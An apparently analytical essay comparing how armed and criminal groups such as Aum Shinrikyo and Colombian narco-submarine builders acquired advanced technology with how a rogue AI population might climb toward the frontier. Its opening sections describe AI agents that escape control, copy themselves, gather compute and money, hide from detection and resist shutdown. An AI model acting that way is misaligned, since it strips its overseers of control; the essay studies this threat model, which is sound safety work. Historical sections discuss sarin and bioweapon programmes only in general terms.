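# Non-state groups' attempts to acquire advanced technology, and what they suggest about rogue AI

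## What is being compared, and why

States and large firms hold most advanced technology because they have the necessary money, laboratories and trained staff. Some non-state groups have tried to acquire it anyway. A non-state group is an organisation outside government that uses violence or crime, such as a drug cartel, an insurgency, an armed cult or a gang that locks companies' computers and demands a ransom. These groups have produced mortars, cargo submarines, chemical weapons and bomb-dropping drones. They have also spent years on projects that failed. There is a small body of research on why some projects succeeded and others failed.

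That literature has become relevant to people who study AI risk, because they worry about an actor that might one day be in a similar position. A rogue AI population would consist of copies of AI agents (AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves) that run without an owner's authorisation, obtain their own computing power and money, and resist shutdown. Gruetzemacher (2026) stresses that the system operates outside anyone's control, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) stresses copying, and describes systems that reproduce themselves, spread across computers and get round obstacles without human help. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) adds that an agent that can acquire cryptocurrency can exchange it for goods and services, including the computers it runs on.

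In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems could not yet reliably combine the necessary abilities. In June, *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, still placed full self-replication slightly in the future, but it relied on a 2025 source for this.

### Why the frontier matters

How dangerous such a population would be depends largely on whether it could raise its own capabilities toward the frontier, meaning the capability of the best AI systems that leading developers have at a given time. Suppose that a few thousand copies of a good model escaped and never improved. They could steal, defraud people and break into badly defended computers, and some of that harm might be severe. But the frontier would keep advancing, and a year later banks, security firms and the police would have better models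 than the escaped ones, as would the honest businesses competing with them for online work. Making more copies would let them do more work, but it would not make each copy more skilled.

*Signals in the Noise* gives one reason to expect improvement. An agent's capability grows with compute (the processors and electricity needed to train or run AI models), so an agent that gains resources becomes more capable and can then gain more. Part of this is surely right, since more compute lets an agent run more copies of itself and work longer on each problem. But training a better model is a much larger undertaking, and *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, a short online essay, argues that it conflicts with staying hidden, because large training runs are easy to notice. An AI that avoids them gains no advantage over other AIs, and it must gather money, allies and computing power at the same time.

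A war game supports the opposite intuition. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* recounts an exercise in Washington in which the players shut down a rogue AI internationally, but needed months to do it. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers, and the players largely agreed afterwards that it would probably have outmanoeuvred everyone else. Their conclusion rests mostly on the assumption that the hidden system was a superintelligence, which had no need to catch up with anybody. A population of rogue AIs that starts at or behind the frontier, and has to become more capable while others hunt it, is harder to judge.

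### Why human groups are a candidate comparison

Some human groups have been in roughly that position. The National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), a US research centre, describes armed groups that must work in secret while security forces try to track them down. A rogue AI population would also work in hiding. Like a cartel, it would have no legal standing, so it could not sue a supplier who cheats, rent a laboratory in its own name or advertise openly for engineers. It would also face opponents with more money, more equipment and legal authority, as cartels do.

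Other comparisons fit less well. A computer worm spreads and hides but makes no plans. A state under sanctions does plan, but it also has territory, courts and taxes. There is no record of rogue AI populations to study directly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that defence planning has traditionally dealt with state and non-state human opponents rather than self-directed AI systems.

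Analysts already compare rogue AI to insurgents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at RAND, a US research institute, in which participants played the president's senior security advisers and responded to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND named the scenario "Robot Insurgency". The name shows that analysts find the comparison natural, but not that it is sound. Unlike an insurgent, software can copy itself quickly, but it needs human hands or a robot to weld a hull. Whether such differences matter depends on what held the human groups back.

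### Complex engineering and tacit knowledge

Complex engineering is work that must combine several technical skills and many dependent steps to produce a working device or system. A submarine needs a watertight hull, an engine, steering and air for the crew, and a serious fault in any of these can make the whole project fail. A group can therefore do nearly everything well and still not produce a working device. If a project has twenty steps and the group has a 90% chance of getting each one right, it has only about a one in eight chance of getting them all right on the first pass (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). The group can go back and repair what failed, provided that its money lasts and nobody raids the workshop in the meantime.

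Part of the difficulty is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice or from a skilled person and that written instructions do not fully convey. A bread recipe gives the weights and the kneading time, for example, but a beginner following it can't tell by touch when the dough is ready, as an experienced baker can. Similarly, a group that obtains a weapon's design still has to recruit someone with the skill to build it or learn through many failed attempts. For a group in hiding, each failed attempt costs money and risks drawing attention.

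### The START case studies

The most direct study of complex engineering by non-state groups is a project led by Gary Ackerman, who directed the unconventional weapons and technology division at START, and funded by Sandia National Laboratories, a US government weapons laboratory. Ackerman (2016) explains in *Designing Danger*, a special issue of the *Journal of Strategic Security*, that the project was motivated by a lack of research comparing actual attempts. Assessments of the threat from such groups depend on whether a group wants to carry out complex engineering and is able to, but researchers had done little to compare attempts across groups, technologies and periods.

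The project chose six cases.

| Group | Kind of organisation | Engineering effort studied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provisional Irish Republican Army | Insurgents fighting British rule in Northern Ireland | Mortars |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Japanese cult | Chemical and nuclear weapons |
| FARC | Colombian insurgents | Submersibles and submarines for smuggling drugs |
| Los Zetas | Mexican criminal organisation | A private radio network across Mexico |
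| Hamas | Palestinian armed movement | Attack tunnels from Gaza into Israel |
| A.Q. Khan network | Smuggling ring around a Pakistani nuclear scientist | Supply of nuclear technology |

Researchers asked much the same questions about each case: why the group decided to attempt the work, how it carried the work out, and what determined the result. *The Provisional Irish Republican Army and the Development of Mortars* (Ackerman, 2016), for example, covers why the group wanted mortars, how it worked on them for almost as long as it was active, and what conditions led to its success. In a closing article, Ackerman (2016) compared the six cases on decision, implementation and outcome. He drew from them a set of hypotheses and some signs that might help an intelligence agency recognise such a project, but presented all of these as needing confirmation. At least some of the groups achieved what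 he called "genuinely impressive feats of engineering", though success was by no means assured.

START's six cases are a small sample, and they include only groups that had already committed to a large technical effort. Groups that considered such an effort and dropped it, or that the police broke up in the first month, are missing. The cases can therefore suggest what helped and what hindered, but they cannot be used to estimate how likely a group is to build what it sets out to build. The Khan network grew out of a state's nuclear programme and had states as customers, so it is better evidence of how technology moves than of what non-state groups can make for themselves.

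### Four routes to technology

A group that wants a technology can build it, buy it, steal it, be given it, or modify commercial goods. START's comparison suggests that building is often the only option left when a group's existing equipment is no longer enough and it cannot get what it needs from outside.

Building means the group itself designs and makes the technology from materials and parts that do not already do the job. This route requires the most complex engineering and usually the most tacit knowledge.

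A group that modifies commercial goods can avoid most of the manufacturing. The Islamic State, the jihadist group that held much of Iraq and Syria in the mid-2010s, did this with its drones. Don Rassler's chapter in *On the Horizon* (Ackerman, Burnett and colleagues, 2019) describes a weapons system that the group assembled from commercial components.

A group that buys or steals a technology gets the finished product or its finished parts. Historically, this has shaped where violence occurs as well as how. A review of Audrey Kurth Cronin's book *Power to the People* in the defence magazine War on the Rocks cites her count of 1,291 reported bombings, the vast majority of them within 150 miles of a factory that made high explosives.

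A group may also receive technology as a gift, usually from a state sponsor (a government that gives it weapons, money, training or shelter). The group then needs to know how to use and maintain the equipment but not how to make it, and it depends on the sponsor's continued goodwill.

Groups combine these routes and switch between them as prices and risks change. Veillon (2026) argues in *From Filament to Firepower* that armed groups can now 3D-print guns they once got from smugglers, foreign sponsors and captured stockpiles, which shifts part of the supply from buying and gifts to building.

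For the routes that involve a supplier, *On the Horizon* also contains a model by Rebecca Earnhardt and Ackerman of how a transfer unfolds. The supplier may be a company, a state, a criminal organisation or another violent group, and there may be go-betweens. Somebody has to want the transfer and start it, the parties have to find each other and agree terms, the goods or know-how have to change hands, and then the recipient has to get the result it wanted. A transfer can fail at any of these stages, for example because no seller turns up, the bargaining collapses, the supplier changes its mind or the shipment never arrives. Earnhardt and Ackerman suggest that recipients do better if they hold territory or if they mix legal and illegal channels. They built the model from a review of earlier writing, in a pilot project, and had no dataset of transfers to test it on, so its claims are plausible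 guesses.

Each route has a rough counterpart for a rogue AI population. Building would mean training a new model. Modifying would mean altering an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run or change it. An AI could also buy computing power, steal a developer's unpublished model, or get what it needs from a human ally. *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* says that an AI in partnership with a power-seeking billionaire would have the advantage over one on the run.

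### What counts as success

Accounts of these groups often use the word "success" for quite different achievements. Three are worth keeping apart:

- The device works. The submarine floats, dives and arrives.
- It serves the group's purpose. The submarine delivers enough cocaine to repay its cost, or the mortar changes what the enemy can safely do.
- It narrows the gap with states. The group can now do something that previously only governments could, or can hold its own against a government's forces where it could not before.

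A group can achieve one of these without achieving the next. A device may work but be useless because it cost too much or came too late. It may also serve the group well without narrowing the gap with states, because a smuggler only needs to evade a navy, not match it.

A claim that a group has narrowed its gap with states also has to specify the kind of fighting and the period. The review in War on the Rocks credits the AK-47 rifle with giving small insurgent units at least parity with government troops in close fights, but a rifle does little against aircraft. Rassler says the Islamic State's drones challenged states' ability to respond "at least for a period of time". States also keep improving, so a group can get steadily better and still fall further behind. Whether the gap narrows is the most important measure for the comparison with AI, because the gap between a group and a state corresponds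 to the gap between escaped agents and the frontier. Agents that covered their own costs and avoided shutdown would have methods that worked and served their purpose, but they might still be falling further behind the frontier every month.

### Two expectations

One view is that groups outside the law will remain a nuisance, though sometimes a deadly one, because technology is hard to build in hiding. The history of the most advanced weapons supports this view well. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Small Groups, Big Weapons* notes that only nation-states have had the capacity to develop weapons of mass destruction, given the capital, infrastructure and expertise required. Secrecy makes all of these harder to assemble. A hidden group cannot test freely, recruits from a small pool, and loses skilled people to arrest or death, along with any knowledge they had not written down. On this view,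 a rogue AI population would have very few resources, if it survived at all.

The other expectation is that persistence and money eventually overcome these obstacles. The same report says that commercial technology is lowering the financial, intellectual and material barriers. Gartenstein-Ross, Shear and Jones (2019), in *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?*, describe an adoption curve in which a group achieves a breakthrough with a new technology and its opponents then respond with countermeasures. A group that can pay for failures can keep trying, and it needs only one design that works. The AI counterpart is the fear, expressed in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, that AI systems able to copy themselves and adapt in the wild would mark a point of no return.

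The two expectations predict different results for groups that had years, money and a secure place to work. If persistence is what matters, those groups should have moved steadily closer to what states can do, and countermeasures should only have delayed them. If the difficulty of working in hiding is what matters, extra years and money should have produced more devices of much the same class, or expensive failures. A third possibility is that persistence is enough to build a device that works and serves its purpose, but catching up with states takes something else.

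## Aum Shinrikyo's attempt to build weapons from published science

In the early 1990s Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, had most of what groups in hiding usually lack: money, buildings, science graduates and a police force that largely left it alone. Its leader wanted weapons that could kill very large numbers of people. The cult's biological weapons harmed nobody, as far as anyone knows, but it also made sarin, a nerve agent that German chemists had devised in 1938, and killed people with it in two cities. The same small leadership ran both programmes from the same funds, so we can compare the two technologies unusually directly.

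### The prison interviews

Most of the detailed evidence comes from the cult's own leaders. The police had investigated mainly to prosecute the sarin attacks, and nobody seems to have questioned senior members closely about the biological programme, which had no victims. In 2008 Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, began interviewing members held in the Tokyo Detention House, many of whom had been sentenced to death. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) published the results in *Aum Shinrikyo*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. After further interviews they issued a corrected second edition, whose Japanese version is titled *オウム真理教* (2012).

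The prison allowed only an hour for each interview, and at first only half an hour, and did not permit recordings. Only two of the researchers spoke Japanese. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, would not talk to them, so the account of why that programme failed comes from people who worked around him. The most forthcoming informant was Tomomasa Nakagawa, the leader's personal doctor, who saw the weapons work only on and off and was recalling it some twenty years later. Danzig and colleagues point out contradictions and gaps in memory, and they held back technical details that might help another group. Their study is probably strongest on how the cult organised its work and weakest on exact quantities.

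### Money, members and legal protection

In 1984, Chizuo Matsumoto, an acupuncturist with severely impaired sight who later renamed himself Shoko Asahara, opened a small yoga studio in Tokyo that grew into the cult Aum Shinrikyo. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts the membership at about 4,000 in 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. The cult controlled about two dozen properties in Japan and had offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Only a modest fraction of members were renunciates, who cut off their families and gave the cult everything they owned. According to Danzig and colleagues, the number of renunciates grew from 3 at the end of 1986 to 390 three years later. The cult also charged new members thousands of dollars for a ceremony in which they drank a vial of Asahara's blood.

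Bleek cites a US Senate subcommittee's estimate that the cult had more than $1 billion in 1995, while a glossary published alongside his article puts its total wealth at $300 million to $1 billion. Bleek says the cult was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, which is far less than even the lowest estimate of its wealth, so a lack of money did not hold these programmes back.

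The cult recruited at universities, and several of its leaders had scientific or technical training. Asahara gave them titles that imitated government ministries.

| Member | Training | Part in the cult |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hideo Murai | Physics degree, then industrial research at Kobe Steel | "Minister" of science and technology, central to the weapons work |
| Seiichi Endo | Degree at an agricultural and veterinary university, then graduate research on viruses | Head of the biological programme |
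| Masami Tsuchiya | Master's degree in chemistry | Chemical weapons |
| Tomomasa Nakagawa | Medical degree | Asahara's doctor, involved in the weapons work at times |
| Kiyohide Hayakawa | Agricultural engineering, then a large construction firm | Purchasing agent |
| Fumihiro Joyu | Telecommunications engineering, then a month at Japan's space agency | "Minister" of foreign affairs |

The law also helped Aum. In August 1989 the Tokyo government recognised it as a religious corporation, which brought tax advantages and protection against state interference. Officials had refused at first because parents were complaining about children who had disappeared into the cult, but they gave way after Aum's members demonstrated, confronted officials and threatened to sue the governor.

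By then the leaders had already committed murder. In early 1989 they strangled a member who wanted to leave and knew they had covered up an accidental death. In November they murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer acting for members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. Someone found an Aum badge in the Sakamotos' home, but the police took sixteen days to visit the cult, by which time Asahara and several of the killers were in Germany. Bleek attributes the cult's relative impunity to inept policing combined with strict laws protecting religious bodies. Aum thus had something close to a safe haven in a rich and peaceful country, a place where a group can work for long periods without being raided.

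### The election defeat of 1990

Asahara had been predicting a coming apocalypse since 1985. At first he taught that his followers could avert it, later that they alone would survive it, and finally that they should cause it. Before he taught this last doctrine, Aum ran 25 candidates, including Asahara, in the parliamentary election of February 1990. According to Danzig and colleagues, he had decided beforehand that if he could not win control of the country by votes, he would take this as a divine sign to destroy it.

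The campaign cost about $7 million, and none of the candidates won a seat. Asahara received 1,783 votes out of roughly half a million. One senior member ran off with $1.5 million, and many renunciates who had gone out to campaign preferred the outside world and did not come back. Asahara now taught that ordinary people were not worth saving. He ordered four senior followers to obtain the bacterium that produces botulinum toxin.

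The cult seems to have chosen its weapon with little regard for what it could make. When the leaders were planning the lawyer's murder, Asahara asked which poison was the most potent, and one of them answered botulinum.

### Two biological campaigns

Within months the cult had produced an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid, according to Danzig and colleagues, most of it the medium in which the bacteria were supposed to grow. The figure is based on Nakagawa's memory of about fifty batches, and Bleek suggests treating it with some scepticism. There were plain signs that the liquid was harmless. Nakagawa bought 2,000 to 3,000 mice to test it on and saw no toxic effect, although some of the mice died, which left him unsure. One member fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned, but did not become ill.

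The leaders released it anyway, near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religious group. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities did not notice the attacks.

Asahara had meanwhile told his followers to escape the coming disaster by attending a three-day seminar on a remote island. About 1,000 people came, and many of them became renunciates on the spot. The attack had failed completely, but the cult ended up with more full-time members and higher morale, so its leaders probably had little reason to find out what had gone wrong.

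In autumn 1990 the police arrested three Aum leaders for buying land fraudulently. The police did not know that the cult was building chemical weapons facilities on that land. The leaders took the arrests to mean that a raid was coming and dismantled both their chemical and biological facilities.

The cult returned to biology in 1992, this time with anthrax, and Bleek finds no better explanation for the revival than Asahara's whims. In 1993 it produced another 10 to 20 tonnes of material and released it in Tokyo, first from one of its own buildings in a residential district. Neighbours complained about the smell. Police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. Several members inhaled the material without ill effects. A second attempt with botulinum toxin the same year, against individuals and a subway station, also failed.

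Bleek thinks the most likely explanation for both agents is that the cult never had an organism capable of causing harm. If so, it twice began mass-producing organisms that were useless as weapons.

### Sarin in Matsumoto and Tokyo

The chemical programme ran alongside the biological one and eventually replaced it. The cult had sarin by 1993. Its chemist, Tsuchiya, became a renunciate in September 1991 and spent the next year on spiritual exercises, so he probably took little more than a year to make it.

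The cult found the agent harder to use than to make. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 1999) describes a March 1994 attempt to kill the leader of Soka Gakkai, a rival religious movement, in which the equipment malfunctioned and contaminated the attackers. On 27 June 1994 the cult released sarin in Matsumoto, targeting three judges who were expected to rule against it in a land dispute. All three survived with fairly minor injuries, but bystanders died. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin in five Tokyo subway carriages during the morning rush hour.

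Reported casualty figures have changed over the years. The current count for Tokyo is 14 dead and more than 6,000 injured, according to Japan Today's *Survivors, relatives mark 31 years since sarin gas attack on Tokyo subway* (2026) and *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary* (2026). *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, by Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, gives 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured, but counts only people who received benefits under a law for the cult's victims. On the same basis, the agency gives 8 dead and 140 injured for Matsumoto. Zanders, writing in 1999, gave 7 dead and 600 injured there, so older articles understate the deaths and apparently define injury more broadly. ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* (2025) reports that Aum killed 27 people by all methods.

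These were terrible crimes, and sarin worked as a weapon, but it did not achieve the cult's aims. The judges survived. Asahara meant the subway attack as a step towards Armageddon and the overthrow of the government, and it led to neither.

### The plan for seventy tonnes

Asahara allegedly told his followers to make 70 tonnes of sarin, in theory enough to kill everyone on Earth, according to Japan Today's *How close did the Aum cult come to getting a nuclear bomb?* (2025). The article summarises a piece in a weekly magazine, so the figure deserves some caution, but the cult certainly put up a large building for making sarin.

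Later research corrected earlier accounts of how much sarin the factory produced. Olson (1999) credited the plant with a capacity of thousands of kilograms a year. The first edition of the CNAS study held that the factory process had yielded a small amount. By the second edition, Danzig and colleagues had concluded that it had yielded none, and that the cult had made a considerable quantity of sarin in the laboratory. All the sarin that killed people therefore came from laboratory work.

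Nakagawa believed that the cult would have achieved mass production within a few more years. He may be right, and Danzig and colleagues think the chemical programme was capable of more than the subway attack showed. But he was a doctor giving his opinion on chemical engineering, and by 1995 the cult had worked on chemical weapons, with interruptions, for about five years without achieving mass production. A trained chemist had used published chemistry to make laboratory batches fairly quickly. A factory also needs industrial engineers, and the cult got stuck at that stage.

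### Rifles, uranium and earthquake machines

Aum also bought a surplus military transport helicopter, and it bought AK-47 rifles from the former Soviet Union along with equipment to make its own version in Japan. Copying a rifle was surely the most conventional engineering task the cult took on, since it had finished rifles to work from and machinery meant for the job. Bleek gives no count of the rifles it made, but he says its arms procurement suffered from short attention spans and a tendency to dismiss technical problems, as its biological work later did.

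Aum's nuclear project hardly got beyond its first step, and the cult never came close to having a nuclear weapon. Asahara told his scientists to look into nuclear weapons, and the cult bought land in Australia to prospect for uranium. Even if it had found ore, nearly all of the work would have remained, because uranium has to be processed in large industrial plants before it can be used in a bomb.

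Members were also interested in weapons closer to science fiction, such as plasma guns that could vaporise people and mirrors several miles across that would reflect the sun's rays from space. Several travelled to Serbia to search Nikola Tesla's archive for notes on machines that cause earthquakes.

### Why chemistry went further than biology

At the launch of the report, Danzig attributed the difference to tacit knowledge. *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report on CNAS's website, quotes him as saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained chemist can "follow the recipe". The cult's two specialists fit this explanation. Tsuchiya had a master's degree in chemistry and worked as a chemist for the cult. Endo had trained as a virologist but had to grow bacteria, which is a separate craft, so his training was less relevant than it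 looked. It also helped the chemists that they could buy much of what they needed on the open market.

This explanation oversimplifies in one respect, because Aum's chemical and biological programs differed in two ways. Biology was the harder subject for outsiders, and the biological program also had the less suitable specialist. If Aum had recruited an experienced bacteriologist and no chemist, the results might have been quite different. Danzig and colleagues call the reasons for the gap between the programs complex, but still conclude that chemical weapons are more accessible than biological ones to a group that wants to kill many people.

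The recipe explanation also doesn't fully account for the unfinished factory. Written procedures were enough for a chemist at a laboratory bench, but they did not get the cult to industrial production. Both programmes needed practical skill, and the lack of it held back the biologists much earlier than the chemists.

### Leadership, secrecy and the fear of raids

Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), who wrote the Aum case study for START's comparison of six groups, found instead that unchecked fantasy, self-imposed ideological constraints and capricious leadership had held back the cult's chemical and nuclear engineering. Much evidence supports this. Asahara switched projects on a whim, and although the cult had a limited number of scientists, it sent some of them to read about earthquake machines. Danzig and colleagues also describe a preference for making things in-house even when buying them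 would have been more efficient, which may have reflected Asahara's beliefs as well as a wish for secrecy.

But the same leader oversaw both the sarin and the anthrax programmes, so his whims cannot by themselves explain why only the sarin programme killed people. The difference in skills explains that better, though his whims help to explain why the cult tried so many things and finished so few.

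Poor testing is harder to separate from poor leadership. The cult did run tests, and the results in mice were roughly right, but nobody would act on a bad result. Senior members exaggerated the progress of their own projects to win Asahara's favour, and after the failed attack of 1990 they blamed the wind, the equipment and the weakness of the agent. Danzig and colleagues observe that the cult's hierarchy made it easy to start and fund programmes, but gave authority to people who were badly placed to judge the work. A junior scientist who could see that the liquid was useless would have had to tell Asahara, who claimed to read minds and had already ordered several murders.

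Fear of the police hindered Aum's weapons programmes more than police action did. Danzig and colleagues call the official pursuit of the cult remarkably lax, yet its leaders shelved their programmes several times because of occasional police action or just the expectation of it. Aum also avoided legitimate suppliers of organisms because it thought they could trace an order back to the cult. This probably contributed to its never having a dangerous organism.

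Secrecy also shrank the workforce. Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan, but roughly a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the crimes, and a small leadership group did most of the important weapons work. Ordinary members who staffed the production sites often did not know what they were making. This kept the work well hidden but cut the programmes off from whatever skills other members had. Danzig and colleagues expect other groups to face the same dilemma.

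Bleek argues that the cult's biological weapons effort had more faults than were needed to make it fail. Even if the cult had obtained a dangerous organism, it would probably have struggled to grow it. If it had grown one, its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves, and its crude methods would still have made few outsiders ill. Fixing any single fault, including the leadership, would therefore probably not have been enough for the effort to succeed.

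### Whether a less inept group would do better

According to Joyu, Asahara concluded from the biological failures that Americans had exaggerated the danger of biological terrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time. Bleek doubts that the US government planned such a deception, but he agrees that biological attacks are harder than people often claim.

He is not entirely reassured by the case, because he thinks Aum's difficulties owed as much to its bungling as to the inherent difficulty of the weapons, and a later group might be less inept. Danzig and colleagues similarly point to the cult's persistence, noting that it still produced a working nerve agent after repeated failures, one accident after another, and money wasted on bizarre ideas. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* (2018) also takes the case as proof that such weapons are within reach of a group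 of this kind. Zanders accepts that terrorists can acquire them but stresses the "enormous obstacles" and expects whatever they make to be well below military quality.

Bleek's warning is fair but easy to overstate. Some of Aum's faults were peculiar to Aum, and a more sober group would not look for earthquake machines or ignore the results of its own tests on mice. Other faults came from working in secret under an unquestioned leader, as many violent groups do. Aum also had hundreds of millions of dollars and five years of near-indifference from the police, which few groups planning mass murder will have. Bleek himself warns against generalising from a single case as strange as this one.

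The indifference ended with the subway attack. Two days later, police raided the cult's buildings and made hundreds of arrests, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. In April an attacker stabbed Murai to death in public, and in May the police arrested Asahara. Between 80 and 90 per cent of members left. Japan hanged Asahara and six of his followers on one day in July 2018. Three successor groups still exist.

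## How traffickers learned to build narco-submarines

Aum's scientists worked for a leader whom nobody dared to give bad news. The people who build Colombia's narco-submarines work for paying customers, and they usually find out whether a vessel works because they learn whether its cocaine was delivered. In the early 1990s they were building crude craft that could carry a tonne or two, and they have since built vessels that cross the Atlantic with nearly nine tonnes. Traffickers have taken on other engineering projects, including aerial drones and the Zetas' radio network, but captured narco-submarines provide an unusually long series of examples to compare.

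### Why most of them never dive

The word "narco-submarine" covers vessels with different abilities. A low-profile vessel floats with its deck almost level with the sea and cannot dive. A semi-submersible, strictly speaking, can lower itself further, but part of it always stays above the surface. Only a true submarine can travel fully underwater. Navies and newspapers usually call low-profile vessels semi-submersibles too, so a "semi-submersible" in a news report is nearly always a boat that runs on the surface.

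In *Narco-Submarines*, a 2014 collection for the US Army's Foreign Military Studies Office, Ramirez and Bunker identified 33 captured vessels from photographs. Of these, 22 were low-profile vessels, one was a semi-submersible in the strict sense, and ten were submersibles, a category that includes containers towed behind another boat. They found no clear evidence that traffickers had ever operated a full submarine successfully, but their sample is biased because it leaves out vessels that were never caught.

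A submarine has more ways to fail than a surface boat, and a boat that barely shows above the waves is hard enough to find already. Captain Mark Morris, a US naval officer who worked at the embassy in Colombia, writes in Ramirez and Bunker's collection that a patrol ship on its own, with good intelligence about a shipment and a defined search area, has only a 5% chance of detecting it. A helicopter on board raises the chance to 30%, and a patrol aircraft raises it to 70%.

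### The early submarines

The table gives the main vessels up to 2011, with estimates from the same collection.

| Found | Place | Able to dive? | Cargo (tonnes) | Range (km) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1993 | San Andrés islands, Caribbean | No | 1–2 | Unknown |
| 1994 | Near Santa Marta, Caribbean coast | Yes, to shallow depths | Unknown | 370 |
| 1995 | Cartagena, Caribbean coast | Yes, but unfinished | 1.5 | Unknown |
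| 2000 | Facatativá, near Bogotá | Yes, but unfinished | Disputable | 3,700 (planned) |
| 2006 | Near Buenaventura, Pacific coast | No | 4 | Unknown |
| 2007 or 2008 | La Guajira, Caribbean coast | No | 8–10 | 4,600–6,500 |
| 2010 | Ecuador, near the Colombian border | Yes | 10 | Unknown |
| 2011 | Timbiquí, Pacific coast | Yes | 8 | 3,200 |

The traffickers tried the difficult design early. Javier Guerrero, a Colombian researcher who studies the technology of the drug war, writes in an essay for Ramirez and Bunker that the vessels of 1994 and 1995 drew on formal naval engineering. Their builders apparently worked in city workshops and trucked the vessels to the shore. But Colombian naval intelligence suspected that another boat towed the 1994 vessel for most of its journey and released it only near the destination or when a patrol appeared.

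In September 2000 the authorities found a far more ambitious submarine under construction in Facatativá, a town high in the Andes and far from either coast. Russian engineers had helped design it, and its estimated cost was $10 million. It was 30 metres long and would have dived to about 100 metres. Byron Ramirez puts its intended cargo at 150 to 200 tonnes, which is surely too high, because the Timbiquí submarine was equally long and almost as wide but could carry only 8 tonnes.

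### The move to the mangroves

The vessels that began turning up in 2005 came mostly from the Pacific coast, where builders worked in hidden yards among mangroves near river mouths. Many builders started with the speedboats traffickers already used and gradually covered and lowered them, dealing with one problem at a time. Others made new hulls from scratch. Guerrero describes a shift from formal engineering to the boatbuilding skills of local fishing communities.

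The new vessels worked. The US Coast Guard captured one off Costa Rica in late 2006 with about 3 tonnes of cocaine. The head of JIATF-South, the US-led task force that tracks drug shipments in the region, testified that by 2009 there were as many as 60 voyages a year, carrying up to 330 tonnes (testimony reproduced in Ramirez and Bunker). Colombian navy statistics up to 2013 record 82 captured vessels of all kinds and 22 shipyards.

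Ramirez divides this history into distinct phases: experiments until 2004, prototypes in 2005 and 2006, then standardisation. Guerrero objects that builders pursued several lines of development at once, and that no smuggling method ever disappeared. Later events mostly support him. Two true submarines appeared in 2010 and 2011, but simple boats remained the norm. Guerrero recounts in *Narcosubs* that the Colombian navy captured the first electric narco-submarine in 2017. When he wrote, the navy had caught only one vessel in 2018, and it looked less advanced.

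### Ocean crossings

The vessels' range has improved more clearly than their ability to dive. A small submarine that Spanish police seized near Vigo in 2006 had probably been built in Spain to bring cocaine ashore from a ship. The first semi-submersible known to have crossed the Atlantic reached Galicia, in north-western Spain, in November 2019 with about 3 tonnes of cocaine, according to Infobae's *La Marina francesa interceptó un semisumergible sin bandera* (2026). In March 2025 the Portuguese navy stopped another south of the Azores with 6.5 tonnes. Other vessels have crossed the Pacific. The Maritime Executive's *Colombian Navy Captures Unmanned Narco-Sub with Starlink Connection* (2025) mentions one bound for Australia, seized in November 2024 with 5 tonnes.

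The cargoes of 2026 have been as large or larger:

- In January, Portuguese forces intercepted a vessel off the Azores with nearly 9 tonnes, the country's biggest cocaine seizure, according to CBS News' *"Narco sub" sinks with drugs on board*.
- Colombian forces, with US support, stopped one carrying an estimated 10 tonnes and arrested its four crew, as Curaçao Chronicle's *Colombian Authorities, With U.S. Support, Intercept Narco-Submarine Carrying Massive Cocaine Shipment* (2026) reported in February.
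- On 24 February a US Coast Guard cutter intercepted a semi-submersible in the eastern Pacific, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *CGC Forward interdicts suspected narco-terrorists in Eastern Pacific Ocean* (2026). Athrappully (2026), in *Coast Guard intercepts semi-submersible in Pacific carrying 17,600 pounds of cocaine*, gives a cargo equal to about 8 tonnes.
- On 12 November the French navy caught its first. The crew sank it in under three minutes, and the French recovered only 146 kg of a cargo that they put at several tonnes.
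- On 17 November French forces caught another in the Atlantic, with two people on board and no drugs, according to CBS News' *Suspected "narco sub" intercepted in Atlantic Ocean but no drugs found*.

These cases show that traffickers now send 8 or 10 tonnes at a time over long distances. They include only failed voyages, so they don't show how many such vessels arrive. The crossings are still dangerous. In January 2025, a vessel broke in two off north-western Spain while a fishing boat was towing it to port.

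### The vessel without a crew

In April 2025 the Colombian navy found an uncrewed vessel in the Caribbean, and it announced the capture on 2 July. The craft had a satellite antenna for remote control, could carry 1.5 tonnes, and had a range of up to about 800 miles. It was empty, and the navy believed that the Gulf Clan, Colombia's largest trafficking group, was testing it. The submarine analyst H. I. Sutton told Naval News, in *Colombian Navy captures unmanned narco submarine in Caribbean Sea*, that like almost all narco-submarines it was not truly submersible, and that it would be no harder to detect than a crewed boat. Some officials had called it an autonomous underwater vehicle. If its engine failed, nobody would be on board to restart it.

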